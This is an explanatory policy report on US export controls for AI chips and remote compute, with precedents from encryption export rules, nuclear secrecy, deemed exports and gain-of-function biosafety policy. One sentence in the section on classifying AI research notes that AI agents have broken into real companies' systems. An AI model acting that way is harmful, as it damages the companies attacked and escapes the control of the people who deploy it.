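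The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP limit with that chip in mind.

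Exports to China must meet several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000.

The limit for licensed exports had more than quadrupled in just over three years, much as the limit on supercomputers rose in the 1990s. By then, American companies had moved on to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of around 36,000 and remain off limits to China.

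### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can use one in another country over the internet. Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, described reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chip stays where the exporter sent it, so a rule on shipments does little to prevent remote use.

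A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the restrictions on chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

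Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, so 758 chips of the same speed would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A data centre could therefore rent out enough computing power to train such a model without anyone needing a licence under this provision. Training a current frontier model would take far longer. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, but a Chinese company could rent from several unconnected ones and run separate experiments in each.

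The new rule on remote access is harder to apply than the limit on chips, which an exporter can check by multiplying figures from a brochure. The exporter now has to consider who a data centre's customers will be, who ultimately owns them and whether the site counts as linked to others. Customers can also change after the sale, and the rule covers later changes of use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the bureau makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

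The same rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the bureau fears that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

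### Smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on public reports, and the range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade.

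Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which the group had exported or tried to export over about seven months. At roughly $31,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200.

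A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to companies with Chinese headquarters, wherever they operated. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts that Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean owner three weeks later, and that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence to supply Megaspeed, because it was formally a Singaporean company.

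A company's headquarters is a proxy for who controls it, and lawyers can change the registered owner in a few days. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying them to Megaspeed. One of these companies may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres could buy chips freely because the controls don't prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

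On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

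The senators did not learn how many chips had gone missing. McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours stricter controls, considers that the most important question and calls Huang's answers evasive. Investigators have yet to establish whether Nvidia knew what Megaspeed was doing. More broadly, McGuire criticises the government for leaving much of the enforcement to the companies that sell the chips. These companies know their customers better than officials do, but they also make money by not scrutinising them too closely.

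### Whether the controls have slowed China

The strongest evidence that the controls have had an effect is the difference in computing power, which Parrack put at about nine to one in favour of the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But American companies would probably have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway, so the controls explain only part of the difference.

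China has found it hard to make up the shortage with its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At the permitted ratio, China could import 200,000 H200s if American customers bought 400,000.

Some of Huawei's supply was made outside China. Government officials told CSIS that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon that ended up with Huawei, after companies acting for Huawei placed the orders. Huawei's newer chip uses two pieces, so this was enough for about a million chips, five times Kessler's figure for a year of production. According to McGuire, the government had not been fully enforcing its restrictions against such orders, and the November 2026 rule restored those restrictions.

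Chinese models have stayed fairly close behind American ones. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, based on an index that combines many tests of capability. The index covers only released models, so it misses any further lead that American laboratories have in unreleased ones.

The seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in computing power might suggest. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer with a ninth of the computing power would need about 15 months to catch up (log 9 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.23 years). The lag may be shorter because American companies divide their computing power among rival projects and use much of it to serve customers, while Chinese companies rent chips abroad and learn from American models and papers.

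Supporters of the controls argue that they delayed Chinese companies' progress in AI. Without the controls, those companies could have ordered as many of the best chips as they could afford, and the lag might have been shorter or nonexistent. The controls also affect more than the largest training runs, because a company short of chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.

Critics argue that the controls sped up the growth of a rival industry. Early on, a member of Congress sent the bureau a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but the argument is plausible. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia. When they buy from Huawei instead, they pay for its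 next design and improve the software that runs on its chips.

China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even when Nvidia was allowed to sell it. They evidently wanted independence from American suppliers regardless of the controls. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers than subsidies alone would have, but the limits on equipment kept them from serving all of them.

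Both sides may be right, since the controls could leave China with fewer chips now but a stronger chip industry later. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI within a few years should care more about the early shortage. The longer term depends largely on chip-making equipment. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would ban exports to China of a class of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, so that the administration could not lift it as it lifted the ban on the H200.

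| | US export controls on AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Target | China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military AI and surveillance |
| Trigger | A chip's performance, its destination and the buyer's headquarters; for data centres, more than 12 million TPP for Chinese and other restricted customers |
| Detection | Exporters' checks on their customers, laboratory tests, government investigations |
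| Enforcer | The Bureau of Industry and Security, with the Justice Department for crimes |
| Effect | Fewer advanced chips in China; a delay of uncertain length; more demand for Chinese chips |

### What the controls leave alone

The controls do not limit research in the United States. An American company can buy as many chips as it can pay for and use them to train any model it likes. The January 2026 rule also requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. Slowing AI everywhere would require a domestic limit as well. That limit could be set in TPP, much as MIRI's draft treaty counts chips in H100-equivalents.

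The controls also do little to restrict ideas. About half of the improvements that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, which a Chinese laboratory can easily obtain. The 2022 licence requirement for chips does not cover "deemed exports", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States. Other rules do require licences for sharing some kinds of knowledge.

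A shortage of chips also gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to use their H800s more efficiently and published many of the details. American companies with far more chips were free to use the same methods.

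## Secrecy and export rules for encryption and nuclear research

The United States has made two long attempts to control knowledge, which its chip rules mostly don't restrict. It has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret by law since 1946. From 1954 it also treated encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a weapon, but it dropped most of those rules in 2000. A law that stopped researchers from sharing better ways to train AI could last like the nuclear rules or be largely abandoned like the encryption rules.

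### Encryption as a munition

The State Department licensed exports of encryption much as it licensed exports of tanks and missiles, and exporting encryption without approval was a crime. The government restricted exports so it could keep reading other people's messages. A federal appeals court ruling, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (9th Cir. 1999), quotes an official who warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their communications, as foreign armies did.

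The rules on encryption caused little trouble while governments and armies were almost its only users. By the 1960s banks needed it for wire transfers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, disliked the idea, but anyone could now read about it.

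American researchers risked prosecution if they worked on encryption with colleagues abroad. Software companies had to sell weaker versions of their products to foreign customers. In the 1990s, these versions typically used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, so computers trying a million keys a second would find the right one within 13 days. At the same speed, trying every possible value of the 128-bit keys available to American customers would take about 10^25 years.

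Strong encryption spread despite the export rules. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and users soon copied it around the world. Campaigners printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted calls strongly but let police decode them with a court order. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government dropped the plan in 1996.

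That December President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. Under the new rules, anyone could send printed code abroad, but sending the same code on a disk required a licence. Posting code online counted as an export unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it. The government also reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

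### What the courts decided about code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, along with two programs and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all of them, and he sued in 1995. A federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She later found the licensing rules unconstitutional.

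In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the rules gave officials too much power. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, writing "We do not hold that all software is expressive." A licensing system with clear criteria and firm deadlines might have survived.

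The ruling in this case, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, lasted less than five months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel without a rehearing. In 2003 she ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, the kind of concrete injury that entitles someone to sue.

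The second case has lasted better as a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his course. Officials decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. They let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software.

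In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Sixth Circuit judges held that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met that test, because the government had just changed the rules, and they sent the case back to the lower court. Their holding on source code still stands, but it binds federal courts in only four states.

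The January 2000 rule change let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign buyers after a single review. Programmers could post open source code once they had told the government where to find it. Online commerce needed strong encryption and American companies were losing foreign customers, and the lawsuits added to the pressure for change. By acting while both cases were open, the government also avoided a final ruling on whether it could require a license to publish code.

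The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that, while the controls lasted, some people in the field kept quiet for fear of annoying the officials who would decide on their licences. Many websites still accepted the weak keys after the controls ended, which made possible the FREAK attack that researchers disclosed in 2015.

### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity, according to a history cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). That legal analysis looks to nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI.

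The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data. It now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

Government information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Goodale pointed out in *Born Classified* (1979) that the government therefore did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

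The Energy Department decides what fits the definition Congress wrote. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone to presume that new information within the definition is secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification rules on it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private citizens produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, but *§ 1045.90* of the Code lets it leave out all the details, so physicists who read the notice may not learn what has become illegal to discuss.

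### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The department's director of classification and an assistant secretary concluded that much of it was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused, and the government sued.

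Morland said all the information was already public. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed and barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, writing, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. To show how much one idea can matter, he described French physicists in the 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions, a mistake no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

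Warren's main argument was that wrongly stopping the article would do serious but repairable damage to press freedom, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. People make much the same argument for restricting AI research. It justifies a great deal of censorship if a judge accepts a small chance of catastrophe as enough, but Warren had evidence from weapons scientists and two cabinet secretaries that the danger was real.

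By June the magazine had found that two secret reports had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three essential concepts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the ban, holding that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain.

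The ban failed because it applied only to the magazine, its staff and Morland. Other publications printed the information, and the government dropped its case. Morland's article appeared in November 1979 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive Inc*), after a ban that had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb Case*). No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

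| | Encryption export rules, 1954 to 2000 | Restricted Data, since 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Codes that American intelligence could not break | The spread of nuclear weapons |
| Trigger | Sending encryption abroad, which later included posting code online | Information that fits the legal definition |
| Detection | Licence applications and public postings | Review of work by government staff and contractors; authors who ask for advice |
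| Enforcer | The State Department, then the Commerce Department | The Energy Department and the courts |
| Effect | Weaker products abroad and some self-censorship; strong encryption spread anyway | Probably slower progress for some countries, though scarce materials explain much of it |

### Why nuclear secrecy worked better

Many nuclear secrets are specific measurements, such as how much plutonium a bomb needs, or designs that would save another country years of experiments, so an official can recognise them. Someone who learns them must still obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants that satellites can see and inspectors can visit. Encryption had no such obstacles, because a new cipher was ordinary mathematics that anyone with a computer could use.

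It is hard to tell how much the secrecy itself achieved. Since *The Progressive* published its article, only India and North Korea have announced hydrogen bomb tests, which suggests that the need for materials and industry was a greater obstacle than secrecy. Because of that need, secrecy could fail occasionally without disaster.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can recognise the dangerous facts | Often | Seldom in advance, since most advances improve general methods |
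| Users need scarce materials | Yes | Yes for large training runs; no for many experiments or for running a small copied model |
| Users need large plants | Yes | Yes for frontier training; no for ideas |

AI research thus resembles nuclear research when it requires large training runs, and encryption research when it is still developing ideas. The Transformer, for example, would have been hard to recognise as a secret worth keeping, and researchers can test many improvements on a few chips. A single method is also rarely essential, so a developer who cannot learn one company's way of saving computation may find another that works nearly as well.

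Staff also move between AI companies and take what they know with them, whereas bomb designers mostly worked for one government. Theft is a bigger problem for AI than for either precedent, because the stolen weights of a trained model are a finished product, while a stolen bomb design still has to be built.

### When talking to a colleague is an export

American export rules also apply to conversations inside the country. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is exporting it to that person's country. "Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. A chip company in Texas, for example, needs a licence to show the secret design of a restricted processor to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa,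 just as it would to email the design to China.

Two exemptions protect most university science. The first covers published information, which its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The second covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The second exemption applies only to what the research produces, so if the chip company lent its secret design to a university, a Chinese student might still need a licence to see it.

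The policy goes back to a 1985 directive in which President Reagan told agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify any that had to be kept secret. Some countries are stricter. The Dutch government, for example, once demanded an export licence for a paper on a virus.

### An openly published AI paper

A university team that includes a student from China might find a training method that halves the computation a language model needs. Because the team intends to publish, the student can work on the method without a licence. The team can also send its draft to a foreign journal and present it at a conference in Singapore. A laboratory in Beijing can use the method the day the paper comes out, without anyone having had to consider whether it is dangerous.

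If a company discovers the same method and keeps it secret, neither exemption applies. The company would still rarely need a licence to discuss it with foreign staff, because the control list contains little about how to train AI models. It could need one to share the method with someone from an embargoed country or for use in weapons.

Congress or the Commerce Department could add training methods to the list, but under the present exemptions, a company that kept its method secret would need licences for some of its own engineers and could avoid that requirement by publishing the method. To slow the spread of AI research, the government would have to restrict publication too. The Atomic Energy Act does this for nuclear research, and it applies even to academics.

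### Whether the government could classify AI research

Mark and Scher examine two ways to restrict AI under the US Constitution. The government could classify AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research, or require approval before a company trains or releases a model. They consider both policies sound but expect classification to have much more trouble in court.

The difficulty is prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that this is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. To stop a researcher from publishing, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. Mark and Scher treat this as the established standard,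 but it comes from an opinion that two justices signed in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

A typical AI paper would fail that test, because somebody would have to read it, obtain enough chips, train a model, and then misuse the model or lose control of it before any harm occurred. Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, but this does not show that publishing a particular training method would cause a disaster.

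The government's best precedent is Judge Warren's ruling. He accepted that an article could do direct and immediate harm merely by helping other countries build a bomb sooner. The government's lawyers could argue the same about a paper that made superintelligence much cheaper to build. But a single district judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one rested on a specific statute about a weapon that everyone knew could destroy cities.

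A licensing system is more likely to survive in court if it includes the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. Officials would need clear criteria and a short deadline, applicants would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A court would apply a more lenient test if it saw the system as a limit on what models do rather than on what people may say. Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent.

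How much protection a program gets may depend on who reads it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. They think weights are probably unprotected, because weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and mean little to a human reader. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in Bernstein's case. The case is weak support, since the holding concerned only source code and the court later withdrew the opinion, but the argument about human readers is persuasive without it.

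Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy. Courts now expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and no agency has such authority over AI research. Making the rules could also be slow. A major federal rule can go through a White House review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment and a second review of up to 90 days, for a total of up to 240 days. If training methods become six times as efficient every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about three in that time (6^(240/365) ≈ 3.2). Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this procedure. But an agency that could quickly ban a paper without consulting anyone would be more like the encryption office that the Ninth Circuit criticised.

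Even if a law restricting publication were constitutional, it would be hard to enforce. Prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because the evidence may reveal more secrets. The *Progressive* case began only because the magazine sent its article to the government before publication. An AI researcher who expected the government to block a paper could post it first.

These obstacles apply to rules on publishing ideas. Limits on the size of a training run, or on a company's use of its own models, regulate what people do, so they should be easier to defend under the constitution. However, new ideas may eventually make limits on computing power obsolete.

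### Companies that keep their own secrets

The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company can keep its research secret without these problems. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had told the US government first. They chose to withhold their methods, and the statement names no algorithms.

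In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks openly. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at immediate risk.

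Like Szilard's group in 1940, the companies could judge the danger because they understood the result better than any official did. They could also act within days, without a statute or a hearing. But nobody can make them be as cautious with a discovery that would attract customers if published. Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies are hiding a danger or protecting a commercial advantage. The secrecy may not last long either. The two companies reported finding such weaknesses separately, so a third developer may find some too and might not keep them secret.

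## Rules on dangerous biological and chemical research

Biologists have worked for half a century under rules that single out particular experiments. Encryption and nuclear secrecy rules mostly limit what researchers may tell other people, but biology's rules also limit what they may do in the laboratory. This makes biology the closest precedent for regulating AI research by its content.

### From Asilomar to grant conditions

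In 1974 a group of American scientists published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some experiments that used a new technique, recombinant DNA technology, to combine genetic material from different organisms. They worried that somebody might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on precautions. They decided most of the research could resume in laboratories whose containment matched the risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

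This agreement was voluntary until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned it into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Under the current version, a university with NIH support must register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents and violations within thirty days (NIH, 2026).

The guidelines were easy to apply because scientists know whether they are using recombinant DNA. They were also easy to enforce at universities, where few biologists could work without federal grants, but companies could ignore the guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have bound companies too, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote its own ordinance to cover every laboratory in the city.

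As the experiments proved safer than people had feared, NIH exempted most of them from its own rules within a few years, without needing a new law. This is some evidence against Dean Ball's worry that early AI rules would lock society into a bad arrangement.

The technique used in an experiment is still only a rough indicator of its danger. For example, the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA do not cover a laboratory that grows a deadly natural virus without altering it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified human pathogens, and to reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period ended in October 2026, about fifty years after NIH issued the first version of the guidelines.

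### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Asilomar dealt with accidents, but late in 2011 the worry that someone might misuse published results became urgent. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), an NIH official's briefing from that June, used H5N1 as its case study.

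The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (March 2012) defines dual-use research of concern as work that can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture or national security. An official with only this definition would have to guess how significant a threat must be, so the policy starts with two narrower questions.

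The first is whether the project involves any of 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, anthrax, plague and highly pathogenic bird flu. The second is whether it aims to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce, at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
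- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating a listed agent that has died out

Officials apply the vague definition only to projects that meet both tests. If a project also meets the definition, the funding agency and the institution agree on a plan to reduce the risk. They might redesign the experiment, tighten security or decide how to publish the results. If that is not enough, the agency can ask the researchers to leave out details, or it can classify the work or withdraw its funding.

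The list turned a general fear of misuse into criteria that a grant officer could apply quickly, but it left large gaps. It included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. A project to make a coronavirus spread more easily would have passed the first test, so no one would have applied the second.

In 2014 the government gave universities a role in the reviews, with a year to prepare. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records 18 comments on whether to widen the list of agents. Eleven favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven wanted a wider one. One institution already reviewed all its recombinant DNA and high-containment research and expected no extra burden from a wider list. Another commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any project that might produce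 one of the seven effects. The government kept the list because many institutions had never done such reviews. It also left out weakened strains of the listed agents.

### The funding pause and the number of projects

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The SARS and MERS viruses had not been on the 2012 list. The pause initially stopped 21 projects. NIH later let ten continue, and the other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, stayed on hold until the pause ended in December 2017.

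Under a new procedure, funding agencies then sent the riskiest proposals to a committee at the health department, which had reviewed three projects by early 2023. The number may be small because dangerous proposals are rare, or because funding agencies seldom recognise them. Congress's auditors leaned towards the second explanation, because the department had not told agencies what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

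Under the 2012 policy, agencies had to count the projects that met each test and report the totals to the White House twice a year, but did not have to publish them. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how strictly universities applied the rules. Researchers and their institutions did much of the screening, and both would lose time or money if they flagged a project.

### The rules since 2024

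In 2024, the U.S. government combined its policies into one, which had a longer list of agents and a separate category for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

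NIH carried out the order in June with a much broader definition. The definition, given in the University of Maine's staff notice *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), covers research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The suspension stopped 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen stopped too. Because the definition had no list to limit it, it covered nearly twice as many projects as the 2014 pause, including many that were unlikely to start a pandemic.

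The new policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months after the White House's own deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who reviewed drafts for NIH, had told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and keeps seven effects, nearly word for word, as the commenter had suggested before 2014. An experiment now counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and either is meant to produce one of these effects in any biological agent or has a substantial risk of doing so. The government will not fund such research at all. The ban includes "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

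| Project | Under the 2012 policy | Under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| A blood test for Ebola | No special review: no listed effect | No special review |
| Making highly pathogenic bird flu easier to spread | Review, and perhaps a plan to reduce the risk | No federal money |
| Making a coronavirus easier to spread | No special review: agent not listed | No federal money if the consequences could be serious |
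| Making tuberculosis resist a drug | No special review: agent not listed | Depends on how serious the consequences could be |
| Designing a new virus on a computer only | Not clearly covered | Allowed, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person takes part |

Without the list, the policy's scope depends much more on how it describes consequences. Its examples range from a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals to losses in tourism, hunting and fishing. The 2012 wording exempted vaccine studies that had a clinical justification. The new wording drops that exemption, and a footnote says officials should weigh medical benefits against the harm.

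If experts would expect only a "non-trivial likelihood" that a project will produce one of the effects, a new independent board must confirm that the project falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, an analysis for a law firm, notes that how a project is treated can depend on whether its risk is "substantial" or merely "non-trivial". The policy attaches no number to either term. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, nevertheless calls the policy "a single, clear standard".

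Scientists who want tighter rules are also uneasy about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, predicts that it will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats".

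Enforcement is much stronger than in 2012. Researchers must state in writing whether the policy covers their proposal, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. At that rate, someone who filed one false denial a year would have a 68% chance of being audited within four years (1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68). An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours, and can be penalised for failing to recognise the danger. This penalty removes some of the incentive to avoid noticing danger, an incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan feared rules on AI would create.

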